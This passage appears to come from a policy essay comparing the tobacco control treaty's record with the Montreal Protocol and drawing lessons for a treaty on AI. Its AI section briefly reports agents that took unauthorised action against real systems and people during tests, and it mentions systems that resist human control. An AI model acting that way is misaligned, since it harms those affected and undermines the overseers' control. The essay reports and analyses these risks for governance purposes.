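The indirect effect could be considerable, because the treaty's small secretariat relies on WHO. It uses WHO's data to fill gaps in the parties' reports and asks WHO's regional and country offices to help collect dues. The secretariat examined 60 WHO country strategies and briefs and found that 57 included tobacco control and 32 mentioned carrying out the FCTC. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that WHO has dismissed hundreds of staff and that the poorest countries warned against cuts to its technical work, especially at national level. These countries most often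 lack staff of their own.

KFF, an American health policy organisation, likewise says in *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* that WHO's loss of American support and shrinking presence raise questions about its future role. The campaign group ASH predicted that the American withdrawal would set back tobacco control. That is plausible, but the implementation figures predate the withdrawal, so they cannot yet confirm it.

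CAPHRA, a harm reduction group critical of the treaty, used the U.S. exit from WHO to call on governments in Asia and the Pacific to reassess the FCTC, according to Tobacco Reporter's *CAPHRA Urges Review of FCTC Following U.S. WHO Exit* (2026). It also cited criticism of WHO by New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters. A government can criticise WHO without leaving the treaty, but such criticism may make it less willing to fund either.

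### Bad design, or the price of membership?

One can read this record as a failure of the treaty's design. It requires little on several subjects and has no penalties for parties that ignore their duties, so governments predictably adopted the cheap and popular measures and put off the rest.

The other reading is that the treaty gained nearly universal membership because its duties were loose. China and Zimbabwe would hardly have joined a treaty that limited cigarette production or tobacco growing. The Protocol on illicit trade is a rough test of this reading, because its requirements are stricter and more expensive to meet, and only about 40% of the treaty's parties have joined it. Membership may also be lower because the Protocol is newer and some countries see smuggling as a minor problem, but the difference is large.

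Broad membership has brought benefits. The FCTC carried weight in the Uruguayan case partly because so many states had accepted it. With fewer members, it would have been easier to dismiss as the programme of a few rich countries. Broad membership also helps governments that join reluctantly and later change their minds, because a new health minister in Malawi, for example, will find the obligation already in place.

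The second reading is more convincing about how the treaty began than about what followed. Loose wording cannot explain why parties fail to carry out strictly worded duties, such as the advertising ban. It also did not persuade Switzerland, the United States or Indonesia to become parties. A framework convention is supposed to become stricter over time, but the FCTC has hardly done so, and its members let even a voluntary review of their conduct lapse. Stricter duties in 2003 might well have driven away important members. Regular outside checks on the duties that governments did accept would probably have driven away fewer, although the lack of interest in peer review suggests that many would have resisted those checks too.

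## Did smoking fall, or did it move to poorer countries?

The share of people who use tobacco has fallen in both rich and poor countries since 2000. WHO (2025) estimates that 33.1% of people aged 15 and over used tobacco in 2000 and 19.5% in 2024. The number of users also fell, from 1.38 billion to 1.20 billion, although the world had many more adults in 2024. The table uses the World Bank's income groups, in which the three groups below high income make up the low- and middle-income countries.

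| Income group | Tobacco users, 2000 | 2010 | 2024 | Relative change, 2000–2024 | Cigarette smokers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.6% | 27.1% | 19.7% | −43% | 16.3% |
| Upper-middle | 27.5% | 24.6% | 21.5% | −22% | 20.4% |
| Lower-middle | 45.3% | 32.1% | 20.4% | −55% | 7.5% |
| Low | 21.9% | 16.7% | 12.1% | −45% | 7.4% |

The share of people who use tobacco fell in all three of the poorer country groups, whereas it should have risen in at least one if smoking had simply moved there from rich countries. This doesn't rule out displacement, because tobacco use might have fallen faster without it. WHO also counts chewing tobacco and other smokeless products. Only 163 million of the 435 million users in lower-middle-income countries smoke cigarettes, so part of the steep fall there may have little to do with the cigarette companies.

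The number of tobacco users rose from 59 million in 2000 to 65 million in 2024 in WHO's African region, and from 74 million to 98 million in the Eastern Mediterranean. The cause is population growth, since the share of Africans who use tobacco fell by almost half. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* cites an older estimate that the number of smokers worldwide rose from 0.99 billion in 1990 to 1.14 billion in 2019. That estimate does not contradict WHO's series, because it starts ten years earlier and covers only smoked tobacco. A rise caused by population growth still means more deaths, but it does not show that smoking moved from richer countries to poorer ones.

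The change in cigarette sales looks more like relocation. *Identifying Effective Tax Policies to Reduce Cigarette Smoking*, a study of 99 countries, includes sales from 2014 to 2024. (Its charts give the unit as billions, but the numbers only make sense as trillions.) Annual sales fell by 35% in high-income countries, from 1.49 trillion cigarettes to 0.97 trillion, but by only 5% in low- and middle-income countries, from 4.07 trillion to 3.85 trillion. The poorer countries' share of sales therefore rose from 73% to 80%. These figures give companies good reason to concentrate on poorer countries, but they do not show that companies have increased smoking there.

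### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, long before the treaty, so to judge the treaty's effect researchers must estimate what would have happened without it (the *counterfactual*). They cannot assign countries to join at random. Nearly every country joined within a few years, and the few that stayed out, such as the United States and Indonesia, are too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

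One method, called interrupted time series analysis, extends the old trend and compares it with what people actually did. Suppose the average adult smoked 2,000 cigarettes in 1993 and 1,800 in 2003, a fall of 20 a year. If the trend had continued, the figure for 2013 would be 1,600. If people in fact smoked 1,500, the method credits the treaty with the other 100. In its simplest form the equation is:

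Y = a + bT + cX + dXI

Y is the amount smoked, T counts the years from the start of the data, X is 0 before the treaty and 1 after it, and I counts the years since the treaty. The number *b* is the yearly trend before the treaty, *c* measures any jump at the time of the treaty, and *d* measures any lasting change in the yearly trend. If *c* and *d* are both close to zero, smoking continued much as before.

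The other method is a forecast. Researchers use data from before the treaty to estimate how cigarette consumption varied with factors such as a country's income and political system. They then put post-treaty values of these factors into the same equation and compare its predictions with actual consumption. Unlike a simple trend line, the forecast can account for a country becoming richer. But it assumes that an extra dollar of income affects smoking the same way after the treaty as before.

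Both methods also credit the treaty with anything else that changed smoking at about the same time and that the equation leaves out.

### Cigarettes per adult, before and after 2003

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, used both methods on cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. These countries accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarettes and 85% of its people. They mainly asked whether consumption fell faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003.

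They found no significant change worldwide. In their time series analysis, the yearly change in consumption shifted upwards by about 24 cigarettes per adult after 2003, which would mean a slower decline, but the 95% confidence interval (−1 to 49) just included zero. Actual consumption was 5 cigarettes per adult above their forecast in 2003 and 150 above it in 2008, but the gap would have had to reach 364 to be significant at the usual level. The global result also held when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty took effect in each country.

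The margins of error are so wide that the treaty could have moderately reduced or increased smoking without the study detecting it. Still, nothing in the result suggests a large global effect, which weakens the claim that the FCTC has been a great success.

The results by income group attracted more attention. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Europe and Asia differed in a similar way. These are gaps between actual and predicted consumption, so they don't mean that the average adult in a poorer country smoked 500 more cigarettes in 2013 than in 2003. York University's press release, *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019), blurred this distinction by describing the second gap simply as an increase.

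Hoffman and colleagues suggest that stricter rules in rich countries, together with cigarettes becoming more affordable elsewhere, gave companies a reason to move their lobbying and marketing to poorer countries. If so, they write, the treaty might unintentionally have led companies to target people with less protection. Hoffman went somewhat further in the press release, saying the team had found "quantitative evidence that could support that idea". But the study contains no data on what companies spent or where they lobbied, so this explanation for why the two groups diverged is a conjecture that the researchers did not test.

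### The leakage rate these figures would imply

Suppose for a moment that the conjecture is right and that the treaty caused both gaps. With cigarettes as a rough measure of harm, the calculation is then:

leakage rate = (500 × adults in poorer countries) / (1,000 × adults in rich countries)

The companion data paper, *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues, 2019), lists the number of people aged 15 and over in the 20 largest cigarette markets in 2010, which is close enough to 2013 for this purpose. The nine rich markets had 697 million people in this age group, and the other eleven, including Russia, had 2,786 million.

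The poorer countries would then have smoked 1.39 trillion extra cigarettes a year, and the rich ones would have avoided 0.70 trillion. The leakage rate is 1.39 / 0.70, or about 200%. Moving Russia to the rich group lowers it to about 160%. Using rough estimates of the adult populations of whole income groups, based on WHO's 2024 figures, raises it to about 220%.

The treaty would then have increased smoking on balance. The rate is so high mainly because poorer countries have about four times as many adults as rich ones, so 250 extra cigarettes per adult there would cancel out 1,000 fewer per adult in rich countries. A small error in the forecast for poorer countries therefore greatly changes the answer.

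### Why this is not a measurement of leakage

The gap of 1,000 cigarettes in rich countries is too large to be a believable effect of the treaty. The average adult in the nine rich markets smoked about 1,450 cigarettes in 2010, so the forecast must have put consumption without the treaty at around 2,400, even though smoking in rich countries had long been falling. More than a third of the adults in those markets live in the United States, which never joined the treaty. The time series analysis also found no significant change in high-income countries as a group, so the evidence for the fall comes only from the forecast.

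The clearest change was in Europe, where both methods showed a faster decline after 2003. But several Eastern European countries joined the European Union from 2004, and Hoffman and colleagues mention that the EU required new members to have strict tobacco control. Those countries might have adopted the same laws without the FCTC.

Russia illustrates another difficulty with the European result. Its cigarette consumption more than doubled between 1996 and 2002 and then levelled off. An equation fitted to years of rapid growth may predict more growth, which would make the levelling off look like an effect of whatever happened in 2003.

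Rising incomes are an alternative explanation in poorer countries, as Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge. In the 99-country study, a 10% rise in income per person was associated with about 6% more cigarettes sold per person at the same price. The forecast included economic variables, but it could still be wrong if growth affected smoking differently after 2003 than before, for example because many people could afford a daily pack for the first time.

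China matters most. It has about 40% of the adults in the eleven poorer markets, and its annual consumption rose by roughly 750 billion cigarettes in the decade to 2013. That is more than half of the 1.39 trillion extra cigarettes in the leakage calculation. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since one is a rise over time and the other a gap from a forecast, but China clearly accounts for much of the result. Because the state monopoly supplies most of the country's cigarettes, Philip Morris could not have caused the increase by moving its advertising budget there from Europe, and the monopoly was not relocating to escape advertising bans in other countries.

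The result for poorer countries may well depend on China. Hoffman and colleagues repeated their global analysis without China and again found no significant change, but their main results do not include the same check for low- and middle-income countries. In the time series analysis, the decline slowed significantly in upper-middle-income countries, which include China, but not in the 13 lower-middle-income ones. Indonesia and the Philippines, two large Asian markets open to foreign companies, also showed no significant change, although the data leave out the clove cigarettes that many Indonesians smoke. Without China, the leakage rate could be far lower or impossible to tell from zero.

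The number of statistical tests is another reason for caution. The main table of the time series analysis reports 50 tests, one for each of two kinds of change in 25 groups and countries. Even if the treaty had changed nothing anywhere, we would expect two or three of them to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The team ran 42 further analyses as checks. It described the work as exploratory and said it could not be certain that any of the associations were causal.

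The 200% figure comes from dividing one doubtful gap by another, so it is not evidence that the treaty increased smoking. But the study does not show that leakage was small either. If companies did shift their effort, total cigarette consumption in 41 very different countries would be a poor way to detect it.

### Young smokers, before and after ratification

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) later reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They counted smokers under 25, because most lifelong smokers start before that age. They compared the ten years before each country ratified the treaty with the ten years after, in 170 countries. They left China out of this total and examined it separately.

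Ten years after ratification, these countries had 24.0 million fewer young smokers than expected from the earlier trend, a reduction of 15.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the effect could be large or close to zero. Another 2.0 million people aged 45 to 59 had given up smoking.

The estimates by income group are almost the opposite of Hoffman's. The table gives the share of people under 25 who smoked and the estimated effect on that share after ten years, compared with the old trend.

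| Countries | Ten years before ratification | At ratification | Ten years after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 24.9% | 23.1% | 20.6% | +11.5% |
| Upper-middle-income, without China | 19.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | −11.0% |
| Lower-middle-income | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% | −6.8% |
| Low-income | 8.7% | 8.6% | 8.2% | −36.8% |
| China | 10.8% | 10.7% | 13.1% | Outside the main analysis |

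Smoking among the young kept falling in rich countries, but more slowly than before, which is why the estimated effect is positive. In all three groups of poorer countries, it fell faster than the trend. If companies had moved their marketing to poorer countries and recruited young people there, one would expect the opposite. These estimates are therefore evidence against large-scale displacement outside China.

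The −36.8% effect for low-income countries is much less impressive than it looks. The share of young people who smoked there hardly moved, from 8.6% at ratification to 8.2% ten years later. An effect that large is possible only if the earlier trend would have raised the share to about 12 or 13%, but the share had stayed almost level in the ten years before ratification.

The shape of the trend line probably explains this. Paraje and colleagues tried five versions of the equation, some straight and some curved, and chose the one that fitted best. For low-income countries they chose a cubic curve, which can bend twice. Such a curve can fit ten years of data closely and then climb or drop steeply when extended for another ten. It is safer to conclude that youth smoking in low-income countries stayed low and fell slightly, when it could have risen.

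The tax results are more persuasive. In 23 countries, the tax share of the price of the best-selling cigarettes rose by at least 10 percentage points between 2008 and 2012. The number of young smokers there was 28.4% below the trend, compared with 11.5% in the 137 countries with smaller increases or none. The raw smoking rate among young people also fell, from 17.6% at ratification to 14.5% ten years later. Paraje and colleagues estimate that if every country had done as well, there would have been 44 million fewer young smokers.

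Governments that raise taxes sharply may also do more in other ways, such as enforcing smoking bans. The researchers accept this and treat the tax increase partly as a sign of stronger effort. Both groups of countries had ratified the convention, so the result is better evidence about what governments did afterwards than about ratification.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because Hoffman and colleagues count cigarettes and Paraje and colleagues count smokers. If 30 people each smoke ten cigarettes a day, they smoke 300 in total. If three quit and the other 27 go up to twelve a day, the total rises to 324 even though fewer people smoke. This could easily happen in a country where incomes are rising. The health effects also differ, because quitting protects people more than cutting down does.

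Age makes a larger difference. The 170 countries had 153 million smokers under 25 at ratification, while the world had about 1.1 billion smokers of all ages in 2019. If the 24 million missing young smokers had each smoked ten cigarettes a day, world consumption would be lower without them by about 88 billion cigarettes a year, or fewer than 20 per adult. Hoffman's global forecast could not detect a change smaller than a few hundred per adult. Both global results can therefore be correct. The treaty may have kept millions of young people from smoking without visibly changing total cigarette consumption by 2013, and the benefit would grow as those people got older.

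Paraje and colleagues also criticise Hoffman and colleagues for measuring the treaty's effect from 2003, when only five countries had ratified it. The criticism is fair, but Hoffman and colleagues had already repeated their time series analysis with each country's own date and found much the same. A better criticism is that Hoffman and colleagues used data back to 1970, since the trend in the 1970s is a poor guide to what smokers would have done after 2003 without the treaty. But a shorter period makes it harder to tell a trend from a temporary movement, as the low-income result shows.

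The two studies also cover different countries. Hoffman's 41 low- and middle-income countries include China but only about five low-income countries, and only seven of the study's 71 countries are in Africa. Paraje's analysis includes 21 low-income countries and leaves China out. Comparing the two studies' results for poorer countries therefore largely means comparing China with other poorer countries.

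The most technical disagreement is about the data. Hoffman's team collected yearly figures on cigarette production, trade and sales, mostly from governments, and did not fill in missing years. Paraje and colleagues used data from the Global Burden of Disease study, published by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. That study combines 3,625 national surveys and uses a statistical model to estimate figures for years when a country had no survey.

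Hoffman and colleagues had argued in their paper on the dataset that modelled data of this kind are unsuitable for interrupted time series analysis. The method tests for a break in the trend, and a model that fills gaps tends to smooth breaks out. Their example was IHME's earlier series on cigarette consumption, which showed a steady, moderate rise in Russia from 1993 to 2012, whereas the verified figures more than doubled in six years, levelled off and later fell. Paraje and colleagues used a different series, on the share of people who smoke, but IHME produced that one too, using a similar method.

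Smoothing can hide a real effect as well as create a false one, so its use doesn't show that Paraje's result is wrong. But the result is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because smoothing removes much of the random variation that those intervals are supposed to reflect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the 65 countries that had the most surveys. This is a useful check on the overall estimate, but much less so for low-income countries, where surveys tend to be scarce and the estimated effect was largest.

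WHO also fits a trend line to scattered surveys, only four of them from 2024, and such a line could easily miss a change in the pace of decline. In its estimates, the share of adults who use tobacco fell by 11.3% between 2000 and 2005, and then by 10.8%, 10.4% and 10.0% in the next three five-year periods. These steady falls are therefore weak evidence that the treaty did not speed up the decline.

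Hoffman's data have a different gap, because they include only legal sales. When a rich country raises taxes and some smokers switch to smuggled packs, consumption appears to fall by more than it does. In India, a smoker who becomes better off may switch from bidis, cheap hand-rolled cigarettes that the data omit, to ordinary cigarettes. Consumption then appears to rise although nobody has started smoking. Both errors would widen the apparent difference between rich and poor countries.

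Hoffman's data are better for finding a sudden break, but Paraje and colleagues looked where an effect of the treaty should appear first, among people who had not yet started smoking. Together, the studies suggest that the treaty did not transform global cigarette consumption in its first ten years but may have reduced smoking among the young. Neither gives good evidence that the treaty caused smoking to move to poorer countries.

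### The measures work, but did the treaty bring them about?

Much of the evidence people cite in favour of the treaty is about the measures it recommends. The best-known example is a study of 126 countries by Gravely and colleagues (2017). *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade* describes how they compared the use of five measures, such as smoking bans and pack warnings, between 2008 and 2014 with the change in smoking between 2005 and 2015. Smoking fell more in countries that had fully implemented more of the measures.

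Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* and found that the measures work better together. They estimated that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest smoking bans, warnings and advertising bans in 2009 and raised the price of a pack to at least 7.73 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for the cost of living).

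The measures seem to work in poorer countries too. In the 99-country tax study, a 10% price increase reduced sales by about 7% in high-income countries and by slightly less in low- and middle-income ones, not a significant difference. If companies did move their effort to poorer countries, governments there could use the same taxes against them.

Hoffman and colleagues accept all this. They cite Gravely's study and *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018), a review of 128 other studies, as evidence that the measures work where governments fully carry them out. They asked whether adopting a treaty made a difference beyond that. A country might have banned smoking in bars without the treaty, as some had already done, or might ratify it and do very little, as many have.

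*Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found that countries that had been in the treaty longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings in 2018 or 2019, after accounting for each country's income, administrative capacity and laws before ratification. If the treaty led to the bans and the bans reduced smoking, then the treaty reduced smoking. But the treaty may not have led to the bans, because governments keen on tobacco control probably ratified early and would also have passed laws early without a treaty.

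In a published reply to Hoffman, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019) hardly disputed the statistics. They agreed with the overall conclusions but argued that the study undervalued what treaties achieve over the long term, and that the FCTC's measures reflect the experience of rich countries. In India, for example, shops sell cigarettes one at a time, so many smokers never see the warning on a pack. They proposed more help for people who want to quit and more use of less harmful products.

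Yach had helped to develop the treaty at WHO, but by 2019 he headed the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, where the other two also worked. Philip Morris International gave the foundation US$80 million in 2018 and again in 2019. The foundation's rules bar the company from controlling its work, but the company sells heated tobacco, so it benefits when experts recommend less harmful products. The point about single cigarettes is still good, and a ban on selling them singly would address it. The reply also responds to an editorial published with the study, in which Linda Bauld instead stressed the need to fully carry out the treaty's existing provisions.

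### What would show displacement directly

Researchers cannot tell from total consumption whether companies shifted their effort, because too many other things affect consumption. They would need each company's marketing and lobbying spending, sales, prices and new investment for each country and year. Hoffman and colleagues named the lack of such supply-side information as a limitation of their study.

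Hoffman's team wants parties to be legally required to publish yearly figures on production, trade and sales, because the treaty has no standard rules for such data. Governments could collect much of this data by following the guidelines on Article 5.3, which already advise them to make companies report it. For now, researchers rely on what they can gather themselves. According to Global Strategy Lab's *The WHO FCTC*, the team's open database has grown to 82 countries but still ends in 2015, before most of the countries that now require plain packs had introduced them.

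Company figures would allow a fairly simple comparison. Suppose a country introduces plain packs, and company A earns 30% of its profit there while company B sells nothing there. Over the next two years, A raises its marketing budget in other countries by 12%, and B raises its budget in the same countries by 5%. The difference of 7 percentage points is an estimate of how much marketing effort A relocated because of the law, since rising incomes in those countries would have attracted both companies.

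Researchers could then check whether more young people started smoking in the places where A spent the extra money than in similar places where it did not. They would also have to check that A's new customers had not switched from another brand, as many did when foreign companies entered South Korea. They could calculate an actual leakage rate by dividing the number of new customers who would not otherwise have smoked by the number of people at home whom plain packs kept from smoking.

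## What would a treaty need to prevent relocation, and is AI a harder case?

How much a government gains by restricting an industry on its own depends largely on whether the harm added abroad can come back to its country, which a leakage rate doesn't measure. If a cigarette company responds to an advertising ban in France by advertising in Senegal, people in Senegal may smoke more, but the French still smoke less. If France stops a developer from building a dangerous AI system and a developer elsewhere builds it, the system could harm French people as much as anyone.

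### What a country gains by acting alone

The table shows this difference with invented payoffs for two similar countries, A and B. Each pair lists A's payoff and then B's, relative to what they would get if neither acted.

| | Tobacco control | Restraint on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |
| Only A acts | 5, −2 | −5, 6 |
| Only B acts | −2, 5 | 6, −5 |
| Neither acts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

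In a simple two-country example, tobacco control costs each country 3 units in lost revenue and political effort. It prevents 10 units of harm at home if both countries act, but only 8 if one acts alone, because smuggled cigarettes and foreign advertising still get in. When only one country acts, companies also shift some marketing to the other and add 2 units of harm there, so the leakage rate is 2 / 8, or 25%.

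A country that restrains AI loses 6 in income and military advantage. If both countries hold back, each avoids a risk worth 10. If only one does, the risk falls by just 1 for each, and the country that carries on gains a lead worth 5.

On these numbers, A should control tobacco whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of −2 if B acts, and 5 instead of 0 if B does not. A treaty that got B to act too would raise A's payoff from 5 to 7, but A has good reason to act without one. These payoffs are for the country as a whole, however, and a finance minister or a state cigarette monopoly may see only the cost of 3.

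With AI, each country does better by carrying on, whatever the other does (6 instead of 4, or 0 instead of −5). If both carry on, both get 0, although both would prefer 4. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, uses this situation, known as the *prisoners' dilemma*, as a rough model of problems such as ozone depletion, climate change and overfishing. Two citizens in this position could sign a contract that a court would enforce. States have no such court, so the treaty itself must give each of them a reason to join and to keep its word.

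*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers who favour international agreements on AI similarly argue that harm from AI crosses borders and that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

The most disputable number in the AI column is the 5 assigned to the lead. If the lead is worth only 2, a country that carries on alone gets 3, less than the 4 it would get from joint restraint. Each country would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Economists call this a coordination game, and reliable checks on each other might be enough to solve it. If the lead is worth more than 3, the treaty needs penalties or rewards as well as checks. A government that expects an advanced system to endanger its own citizens will put a low value on being first to build it. The danger of frontier AI therefore affects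 both whether the world needs a treaty and what kind could work.

Many AI harms belong in the tobacco column. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it harms the people who use it, and a country can regulate its sale. The AI column applies to risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that resist human control. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that some harm can occur before a developer sells anything. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Rules on sale and use cover most of the danger from cigarettes, which harm nobody until they are lit, but for the most dangerous AI systems it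 also matters where and how developers build and test them.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with relocation

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed a problem closer to the one in the AI column. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that filters ultraviolet light. The extra light causes skin cancer in every country, whichever one released the gas. If only some countries had cut production, factories elsewhere could have expanded and sold them the same chemicals.

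*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, describes the difficulty of attracting countries that would rather stay out of such treaties and of stopping those countries from benefiting without sharing the effort. Its examples are the Montreal Protocol and the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste.

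The Montreal Protocol limits both production and consumption of the chemicals it covers, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, then closes its factory and imports 100 tonnes instead. Its production falls to zero, but its consumption is still 100 tonnes, so the move does not help it meet its consumption limit. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that this double limit reduces leakage and so makes countries more willing to join.

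The protocol also restricts trade with non-parties. The original text, in *Article 4* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban their import from non-parties. The current text, also published by UNEP, dates the first import ban from January 1990 and extends it to chemicals that the parties added later.

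Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay its cuts for ten years to meet its basic domestic needs. The delay could have encouraged factories to move there, but it was temporary, and the export ban kept these countries from supplying non-parties. Barrett stresses that rich and poor countries had to reach the same end point. The FCTC, by contrast, lets its parties' rules differ permanently.

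In 1990 the parties agreed to pay developing countries' costs of compliance through a fund financed by rich countries. It had received US$2.27 billion by July 2007, or roughly US$135 million a year, about twice what donors gave for tobacco control in 2019. Barrett argues that the fund partly replaced the difficulty of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the difficulty of getting them to pay. But it made the trade restrictions fairer, because a poor country that had done little to cause the damage no longer had to choose between a trade ban and a large bill.

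### Why the trade threat was credible

Penalties usually also hurt the country that imposes them. If a country bans imports from a neighbour, its own shops and factories lose a supplier. The neighbour knows this and may not believe the threat. A harsher penalty would deter more but would also do more harm to the country imposing it, so it is often less credible.

Leakage changed this calculation for ozone. A party that had closed its CFC factories did not want factories in non-parties to take their customers and cancel the environmental gain. Banning imports from non-parties protected both its industry and that gain, so the party had its own reasons to carry out the threat. The fear of relocation therefore helped hold the treaty together. As Barrett puts it, leakage makes it harder for countries to act alone but helps a group of countries deter free riders.

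Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. But the ban on importing the chemicals from non-parties applied from 1990, so he probably means that no important country stayed outside the treaty long enough to suffer much from it. Barrett also credits the threat with keeping Russia, which was a party, in compliance. When Russia warned that it might not comply, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade.

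This example supports his wider argument that participation and compliance should be treated together. A state can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, so a penalty for breaking the rules has little effect if the state can leave without consequence. A treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter smaller breaches, because smaller breaches require smaller penalties, which are more credible.

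The Kyoto Protocol on climate change couldn't enforce its limits or make countries join. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could ask for one 130 tonnes more generous. The United States never joined. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target.

Barrett concludes that a treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and require a substantial change in what they do. The FCTC clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the other two. Barrett describes a similar pattern in treaties that negotiators design for everyone to accept, in which every member free rides by doing too little. Tobacco is a milder case, because a government that does too little mostly harms its own citizens.

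Barrett acknowledges that Montreal also had unusual advantages. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap given the cancers it prevented. CFC makers were in the best position to make the substitutes, and the treaty opened a market for these as it closed the old one. Cigarette companies had no harmless substitute that would earn them as much. Montreal's advantages make it hard to tell how much of its success came from the trade restrictions. Barrett still thinks the design is worth copying. In January 2024, according to his Project Syndicate author page, he and others called for narrow, binding climate agreements on the Montreal model.

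### Would trade restrictions work for tobacco or AI?

The FCTC has no trade restrictions against non-parties, and adding them would probably achieve less than similar restrictions did for ozone. The ozone restrictions applied to goods that crossed borders, whereas a cigarette company can relocate by buying a factory and selling to people nearby. Philip Morris's Indonesian business makes cigarettes largely for Indonesians, so a ban on imports from Indonesia would hardly affect it. A trade ban could put more pressure on Switzerland, which exports cigarettes. But parties that buy Swiss cigarettes would gain little from it, since their smokers could switch to another brand.

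For AI, a penalty worth more than 2 would reduce the payoff in the table for carrying on alone to less than 4, so a country would do better to join if the other did. But a country that held back alone would still get −5, so it would want to know that others were joining too. Both countries joining and both staying out would then be stable outcomes. Barrett describes the same effect for trade sanctions in general, where each state prefers to join if enough others do. A treaty can deal with this by taking effect only after a minimum number of important states have ratified it.

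Deciding what to ban is harder. Parties could refuse to buy AI services from developers in non-parties, much as they refused to buy CFCs. But much of an advanced model's value lies in what people make with it, such as software, a drug or an engineering design. Montreal's negotiators also planned to restrict products made using CFCs but no longer containing them, such as some electronics. Experts judged this impracticable, and the parties never adopted the ban, which they turned out not to need. An AI treaty might need one, because products made with AI could be worth far more than direct sales of the models. But a customs officer who inspects a drug cannot tell which AI model helped to design it.

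The penalty might not be credible either. Schwab and colleagues report that developers build the most capable models mostly in the United States and China. If one of those countries stayed outside the treaty, smaller members would have to give up tools their companies use every day to impose the penalty. They would have some reason to do so if they feared a catastrophe, but their companies' competitors in non-parties would keep the tools.

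Trade law is a further obstacle. Barrett thought Montreal's trade restrictions clearly violated the rule against discriminating between trading partners, although no country had complained when he wrote. Cihon, Maas and Kemp report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that negotiators of environmental treaties have since avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to settle in the text how it relates to trade law, which the FCTC's negotiators failed to do for health.

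### Do treaties need penalties?

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, as Steven Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results. Hoffman also led the 2019 study that found no significant change in world cigarette consumption after the FCTC.

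The studies covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties had consistent effects in the intended direction. In the other five fields, treaties seemed to do better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

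Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. This counts against the FCTC, which has oversight and transparency but no penalties. But the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A treaty may have worked even if studies found no significant effect, and according to the summary itself, researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough. The team also converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This let them combine studies of child labour with studies of pollution, but it means that a small effect in a large study can count for as much as a large effect in a small one.

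Governments also did not assign enforcement mechanisms to treaties at random. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the treaty would look effective even if the penalties did nothing. Similar caution applies to the finding that the UN convention on children's rights was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, which would make the treaty a poor explanation of what those governments did next.

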